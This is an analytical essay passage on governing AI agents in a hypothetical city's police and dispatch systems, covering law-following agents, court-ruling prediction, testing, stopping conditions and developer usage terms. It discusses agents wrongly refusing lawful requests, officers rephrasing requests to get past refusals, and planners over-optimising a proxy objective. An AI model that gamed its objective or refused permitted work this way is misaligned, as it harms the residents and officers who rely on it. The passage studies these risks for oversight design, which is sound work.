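How strictly an agent should obey the law is another open question. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan say that perfect obedience to many laws is unnecessary and probably undesirable, for much the same reasons that perfect enforcement is. Someone must therefore choose which laws an agent may never break. The workshop report also warns that an agent could learn biases about whom to refuse. For example, if it learned that men commit more violent crimes than women, it might reject a request from a man that it would accept from a woman, which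 could itself be unlawful discrimination.

### Predicting what a court would decide

To refuse unlawful orders, an agent needs a way to recognise them. One method the workshop discussed is to predict what a court would decide, as Bajgar and Horenovsky proposed for human rights. The agent would consult a human lawyer only about hard cases, since consulting one about every query would make it too slow to be useful.

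Models have become much better at legal reasoning. According to the workshop report, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a standard set of legal tasks. Today's models are stronger still. But an exam question supplies the facts and usually has an answer that lawyers accept, whereas a court case may depend on disputed facts and a judge's discretion.

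Evidence is mixed on whether models decide cases as judges do, and *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists studies on both sides. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and which side precedent supported. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges had done nearly the opposite.

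A model can therefore be worse at predicting judges' rulings because it follows the law more faithfully than they do. Port Ellery would have to decide whether its agent should predict rulings or apply the law as written. An agent that predicted rulings would learn to permit whatever police conduct local judges tend to excuse, whereas one that applied the law as written might refuse searches that any local court would uphold.

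Jonathan Choi was more sceptical in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, because the models' answers changed with details such as the wording of the question. In a police force, the person who words the question usually wants permission. An officer who is refused could rephrase the request until the agent agrees, so the agent would at least have to treat repeated requests about the same person as a single request.

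Even a very accurate agent can be wrong in many of its refusals. Suppose that Port Ellery's agents receive 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 are unlawful, and that they judge 99% of both lawful and unlawful requests correctly. They would block 99 unlawful requests and let one through, but they would also block 99 lawful ones, so half of all refusals would be wrong. Officers would soon ask for a way to override refusals, and in an emergency they would have a good case.

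Better legal reasoning can't fix false or missing facts. Nothing suggests that the judge who dealt with Osorio's warrant misunderstood probable cause. An AI agent that received the same incomplete account might have approved the arrest too. An agent's prediction that a court would allow a search should never replace a warrant, because a court can summon the officer, hear the other side and require him to answer for what he left out.

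### When the law permits too much

An agent that understands the law perfectly will still carry out a search that the law should forbid. In September 2026, Reason's *No warrant, no suspicion, no problem* criticised American courts for allowing police to search Flock's records of car movements without a warrant. Less than two weeks later, a federal judge held that one such search was unconstitutional, writing that Flock's national network was quickly approaching a dragnet and that the officer should have obtained a warrant (Koebler, 2026, *Federal Judge Rules a Flock Search Was ‘Indiscriminate Mass Surveillance’ and Unconstitutional*).

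An agent that predicted rulings in September might well have approved the search that the judge condemned in October. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so a law-following agent could still allow the same search elsewhere. It would be applying the law correctly in both places, but a driver's privacy would depend on where she was.

Agents could also make a bad change in the law take effect faster. If legislators abolished a warrant requirement, a human police force would need time to retrain, and some officers would hesitate to use the new power. Agents that track changes in the law could start using it within minutes.

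Governments also interpret the law for themselves until a court corrects them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask whether compulsory law-following would interfere with the US president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think it would not but consider the question open. The answer matters in practice because, if ICE's agents took their understanding of the law from ICE and Thompson's account is right, they would treat a face match as conclusive evidence that someone is not a citizen.

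Legislators have to supply the protection that the law lacks. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech. Port Ellery's council can set stricter limits for its own systems, such as the warrant rule for searches of car movements. Its agents should then obey the stricter rule, even if a court would have allowed the search.

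### A city with no violations

One hypothetical city has ten plate readers, and auditors there found three unlawful searches last year. Another has 2,000 plate readers, keeps every record for a year, and had no unlawful searches. The second city would rank as freer by a count of violations, even though its police could reconstruct almost any resident's year in a few minutes. Pettit would say that the police dominate residents by holding that power, provided they can use it as they please.

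Prosecutors in Kentucky have charged a police officer with misusing Flock cameras to track the mother of his child, according to WDRB's *Judge enters not guilty plea for Shively police officer*. If the charge is true, his log showed no misuse until the first such search, even though he already had the access to do it.

Rules can reduce domination if the people they restrict can't change them. If only the council, and not the police chief, can lift the limit on searches, residents depend less on the chief's restraint but more on the council's. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that this problem has no end, because any group strong enough to restrain the powerful could also dominate others. Pettit answers that power doesn't dominate people who share control over it on equal terms. In Port Ellery, residents would need to be able to find out what the cameras do, object to it, and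 vote out the councillors who approved it, and software can't provide any of that.

American courts can offer little help, because they usually require a person to show that she has suffered harm or is about to. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it couldn't show that the government would intercept their messages. The European Court of Human Rights has been more open to such challenges. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), it let a group of lawyers challenge a law on secret surveillance without proving that anyone had watched them, because the existence of such a law could itself threaten people's freedom to communicate. But it upheld the law because it judged the safeguards adequate.

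Residents also can't object to surveillance they don't know about. The Associated Press found that the Border Patrol had hidden some of its plate readers in ordinary traffic equipment, according to OPB. Drivers passed them every day with no reason to complain, and they could not have learned about the cameras from a log of unlawful searches.

Once people know, the decision belongs to their elected representatives, who can remove the power altogether. A council that takes down 1,900 of its 2,000 cameras protects residents from every future police chief, including one who would rewrite the rules. It also has to accept that the police will sometimes fail to trace a kidnapper's car that a removed camera would have recorded.

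## Testing the specification and deciding who may change it

If Port Ellery's council decides to keep a power, the council needs to know how the system will affect residents before the whole city depends on it. In *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management*, Purves and Jenkins (2023) write that evaluation should ideally begin before a police force uses patrol management software, and that adopting the software may be unethical if forces and developers can't meet the framework's standards. Port Ellery can test its two systems in a simulation, then a silent run, then a controlled trial, and finally through audits in daily use.

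### Simulation and silent running

The simulated city needs a true crime rate that the planner can't see, so that the council can compare the planner's estimates with it. The council then runs the planner several times, letting it optimise harder each time. For example, the planner could pick the best of ten random patrol plans, then the best of 100, and so on.

Suppose an average plan prevents 10 burglaries a month and requires 100 stops, and the planner's estimates of burglaries prevented by different plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Also suppose that half of any plan's apparent advantage is forecasting error, and that each extra burglary a plan is expected to prevent comes with ten extra stops.

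| Plans to choose from | Burglaries the planner expects to prevent | Burglaries actually prevented | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 131 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 12.5 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 16.5 | 13.2 | 165 |
| 10,000 | 17.7 | 13.9 | 177 |

Choosing from 10,000 plans instead of ten prevents about two more burglaries and requires 46 more stops. The objective doesn't mention stops, so the council will notice the rise only if it decided beforehand to record them. The council should list everything the objective leaves out, such as searches, records opened, and minutes of drone video over homes, and how each is distributed across districts. The simulation should also cover several years, with patrols adding to the crime records, because the runaway loop in the urn model takes time to develop.

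The real benefit can also fall as optimisation increases. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested this on language models by using one scoring model as the true goal and training other models to imitate it. When they selected the best of *n* answers according to an imitation, the true score changed by roughly *d*(α − β*d*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* measures how strong the selection was and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The true score therefore peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then declines. A city's curve may have a different shape, but the council needs to know whether it has a peak. The council should repeat the simulation whenever the supplier upgrades the planner, because the new planner may act as the old one would have if it had many more plans to choose from.

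In a silent run, the system receives real calls and data and records what it would have done, while people run the service as before. If the dispatcher's grades differ from the nurses' on 200 of 5,000 calls, other nurses can review those 200 without knowing which grade came from the machine. The council can also count the records the dispatcher would have opened. A silent system still reads what callers say, so the council has to authorise the run and set a date for deleting the data.

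The council should decide in advance what it will count as an error. Oswald (2022), in *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI*, describes a recommendation from an ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police in England. The committee recommended that nobody use a predictive model until the force had worked out how to identify false positives and false negatives and what could happen if officers acted on them.

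A silent run can't show how staff will respond. In Copenhagen, the software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but showing them its alerts made no significant difference. The city also needs a trial to learn what the planner's patrols would prevent or discover, because patrols don't follow its plan during a silent run.

### What the predictive policing trials measured

Police forces tested predictive policing in the field during the 2010s, and most of the results concerned crime. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial in Los Angeles in which PredPol's algorithm and a police analyst each chose small squares of the map every day. Officers received one of the two sets at random, without knowing whether the algorithm or the analyst had chosen it. Across this trial and one in Kent, England, the algorithm's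 squares contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' squares. Patrols in the algorithm's squares in Los Angeles reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols in the analysts' squares had no significant effect. The 7.4% figure depends on how much time officers spent in the squares, and the researchers did not assign that time at random. Some of the researchers had founded PredPol.

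The follow-up study, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), found a similar ethnic mix of arrests whether the algorithm or analysts chose the squares to patrol, a result PredPol's founders pointed to. It also found more arrests in the algorithm's squares, but not after adjusting for the higher crime there. The study did not count people whom officers stopped and released, so police could have stopped more innocent residents without affecting the result.

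In Shreveport, Louisiana, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) compared districts that received forecast maps with districts that used conventional maps, and found no significant difference in property crime after seven months. The trial involved few districts, and commanders didn't keep to the plan, so the result is only weak evidence that forecasts are useless. Hunt and colleagues also report that some officers used the forecasts to stop people in the marked squares for breaking minor local rules or looking suspicious, then ran their names through police databases. Burglary counts don't measure how many people officers questioned and let go.

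*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. In the first, officers were only told where the software predicted crime. Marked cars patrolled those places in the second group and unmarked cars in the third, while the fourth carried on as usual. Property crime fell by 31% with marked cars, and by 40% in the eight hours after their patrols, but the areas were so small and the crimes so few that chance could explain the results. The other methods had no meaningful benefit. If the effect of marked cars is real, it suggests that thieves respond to seeing the police, which would favour visible patrols in which officers don't stop anyone.

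Chicago's system listed people instead of places. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, studied 426 people whom the police had rated most at risk of involvement in gun violence. Those people were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on the list, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that detectives may have used the list to find suspects. If so, this was function creep, because the list was partly meant to protect people. The researchers noticed this possibility because they had counted arrests as well as shootings.

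Researchers in the Montgomery County drone trial counted the calls that ended without an officer attending. Port Ellery could count these too, along with the minutes of video recorded away from the scene.

The city could test its planner by choosing at random which weeks to use the forecasts and which to run ordinary patrols. Weeks are safer than days because the Philadelphia results suggest that a patrol's effect can outlast the shift. If Port Ellery has 800 burglaries a month, it would need about seven months to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.4% reduction. Harm to liberty can show up much sooner. If officers made 60 stops in the planner's weeks during the first month and 30 in an equal number of other weeks, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so the council shouldn't wait for the burglary results before reviewing the stops.

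### Stopping conditions

Someone has to decide beforehand which results would end the trial or switch off a system in daily use. By the time bad results arrive, the police chief may have praised the system in public and dismissed the analysts it replaced. Chicago kept its list until late 2019, three years after the evaluation came out. Port Ellery's conditions could be:

1. Stops per resident in any district are significantly higher than under ordinary patrols for two months in a row.
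2. An audit finds that officers failed to record more than 5% of stops.
3. The system opens a data source that is not on its approved list, even once.
4. Nurses find that the dispatcher graded more than one in 200 life-threatening calls as less urgent.

The first condition requires two months because random variation will sometimes look like a real increase. If a monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, each district has a 46% chance of at least one a year. Requiring two in a row cuts that chance to less than 3%. But when the increase is real, residents face a second month of extra stops.

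An auditor can test the second condition by comparing body-camera video with the stop records. If she picks 60 stops at random from the video and finds a record for each, she can be about 95% confident that officers leave fewer than 5% of stops unrecorded. Without this check, the police could meet the first condition by writing less down.

The auditor should be able to stop either system without the police chief's agreement, and only a council vote should restart it. Stopping the patrol planner is fairly safe, because crews can return to their old routes. Stopping the dispatch system could leave callers waiting, so staff need to practise working without it. If they can't manage for a night, the auditor will be reluctant to stop it when the conditions are breached.

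### Who can change the specification

A police force that controls its own specification can correct mistakes quickly, and it knows its work better than outsiders do. It can also admit failure. Oswald records that analysts at West Midlands Police dropped a project to predict community tension after they failed to link reports of tension to violence. But the specification also limits the force itself. If London's police can extend their own camera policy from vans to fixed sites, a limit in that policy lasts only as long as the force wants it to.

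An elected council can take that power away with a surveillance ordinance, a local law that requires the council's approval before an agency buys or uses surveillance technology. More than 20 American cities and counties have one. The agency typically has to publish a proposed policy, describe the likely effects, attend a public hearing, and report every year on how it used the technology. Councils sometimes refuse, and in 2020 Santa Cruz, California, one of PredPol's first customers, banned predictive policing.

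San Diego passed its ordinance after residents learned that police were using video from streetlights the city had bought to save energy and study traffic. In 2023 the city's new privacy board advised the council to reject a plan for streetlight cameras with plate readers, but the council approved it. The elected council made the decision in public, so this was not authority expansion, but it shows that an ordinance guarantees a vote but not its outcome. San Francisco voters weakened their city's ordinance in 2024, letting police try new technology for a year before legislators approve a policy for it.

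An ordinance also works only if officials recognise what it covers. In *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2019) found that government employees sometimes didn't realise that their surveillance tools relied on algorithms. Port Ellery should therefore require a vote on any change to what a system optimises, what it can access or which model it runs on, whatever the supplier calls the update.

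Most councillors can't judge a statistical model, so an ethics committee can help. The West Midlands committee has volunteer members with expertise in data science, law and human rights, along with community representatives. It reviewed 18 projects between April 2019 and September 2020. It advised against the Most Serious Violence project, mainly because the model was right about at most 38% of the people it flagged and because the project had too few safeguards against coercive police action. When reviewing a study of rape cases, the committee asked the force for an assurance that it would not use the results to avoid investigating difficult cases.

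Oswald chairs the committee and acknowledges that this could make her too supportive of it, but she also describes its weaknesses. It can't demand information, start an investigation, insist that the police take its advice or audit whether they did. It had not been able to study a tool in live use, and its project-by-project reviews could miss the combined effect of many tools. Port Ellery could fix some of these weaknesses by requiring the police to respond publicly to the committee's advice before any vote, and by giving its auditor access to the systems.

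A regulator can order changes to a police system or block its use. In 2018 Britain's Information Commissioner required the Metropolitan Police to change its database of suspected gang members, and the force later removed hundreds of names. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority blocked a live facial recognition system before police had used it, because the law gave no adequate basis for it. But regulators enforce national law, so they would have no reason to object if Port Ellery's police tripled the number of lawful stops.

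### What developers' terms allow

If the dispatcher runs on a commercial language model, the model's maker also has a say. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid any use for law enforcement without the company's review and approval. In an earlier version, that rule mentioned only national security and intelligence. The current terms also forbid live biometric identification in public places, predicting solely from personal traits or profiling that someone will commit a crime, and automating high-stakes police actions without human review. These rules resemble those in Europe's AI Act, but they apply to customers everywhere. But OpenAI can grant exceptions to some of its restrictions case by case.

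OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships also rule out mass domestic surveillance and automated findings that a person meets the legal standard for surveillance or arrest. The surveillance ban covers only "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, so it might allow a programme that a legislature had approved with some limits, even if the programme covered everyone. OpenAI says it is not the right institution to oversee governments.

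The rules of its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed on 12 November. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they forbid tracking people without their consent, whether live or through stored data. Claude also may not decide or recommend whom the police should investigate, arrest or charge. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, prompted partly by misuse for surveillance over the past year. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) restricts how customers use its products but does not bar any line of business, so it does not exclude police forces as such.

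These terms could affect Port Ellery in ways the council wouldn't expect. A planner that ranks streets does not recommend whom to investigate, but a dispatcher that traces a missing seven-year-old's phone is tracking someone who hasn't consented. Cornelißen's list of permitted uses includes fraud checks that customers have agreed to, but not searches for missing people. The council should ask for a written answer on whether the terms allow such tracing before it builds the system.

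Developers can enforce their terms by closing accounts. In February 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). Resellers may add their own rules. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reports that in 2024 Microsoft barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. But these terms don't apply to a planner that doesn't use the company's models, and a city could run an openly available model on its own computers.

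Developers can also easily change their terms. An earlier Anthropic policy barred law enforcement applications, with some exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy*, the company later let police in more countries use its products for tasks such as call-centre support and summarising documents. In 2025 Google dropped a promise not to build surveillance technology that violated international norms. Residents of Port Ellery had no vote on these changes. A developer's terms may stop the council from doing something harmful, but they can't replace the council's own limits.

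### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Governments have also objected to these terms. In September 2025, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reported that American law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance. A larger dispute began in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" wording in its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

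On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk and the department ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using them.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one version of the designation and blocked the government-wide ban because she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted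 Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, and Morse predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the government's position, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical technology shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses. The argument has some force for a city too, because Port Ellery's voters can remove their councillors but not Anthropic's directors, and people could die if a dispatcher stopped working during a flood. But allowing "any lawful use" would remove the developer's limit where the law permits too much, as it may with searches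 of car movements. Anthropic told the appeals court that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If fear of punishment deters companies from refusing, cities will have even less reason to rely on their terms.

Port Ellery can deal with the risk of a shutdown by writing a contract that requires notice before the supplier changes its terms or model, and by keeping a dispatch method that works without the supplier or its model. It can then let the developer refuse to take part, but not loosen the city's rules.

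### Clauses, tests and amendments

No one should be able to loosen a clause that restricts them. Tightening one is usually safer, so the police chief could lower the limit on stops immediately and report the change to the council afterwards. Tightening the dispatcher's restrictions needs more caution, because withdrawing its access to phone locations might delay an ambulance. In the table, "council" means a public vote after the ethics committee has published its advice.

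| Clause | Test | Sign of failure | Who may amend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's objective: less reported burglary and serious violence, weighted by harm | Simulate with true crime hidden from the planner, at increasing optimisation strength | Expected benefits rise much faster than real ones | Council |
| Planner's price on intrusion | Double the crime rate in the simulation | Stops jump without a vote | Council |
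| Limits on stops, by district and by person | Controlled trial; compare body-camera video with records | Stops exceed a limit or go unrecorded | Council; police chief may lower them |
| Planner's data, including retention and links between databases | Compare a sample of searches with case files | Searches match no real case; old records remain | Council |
| Dispatcher's objective: shortest time until a suitable vehicle arrives | Silent run, with nurses grading urgency; yearly comparison with survival | Times improve but patients do no better; distant calls get lower grades | Council, on medical advice |
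| Dispatcher's permissions | Have testers request forbidden and expired access | One request succeeds | Council; auditor may suspend access that isn't needed to send help |
| Emergency powers | Rehearse a flood, a missing child and a protest; review every declaration | Renewals become routine; no one was in danger | Council, but not during an emergency |
| Human approval of intrusive steps | Include wrong recommendations in drills | Staff approve them | Council |
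| Stopping conditions for both systems | Switch each system off in a drill | Staff can't run the service; managers delay the shutdown | Council, before a trial and never during it |
| Model and supplier updates for both systems | Repeat the simulation and silent run | The new version stops more people or opens more records | Council approves; supplier may only propose |
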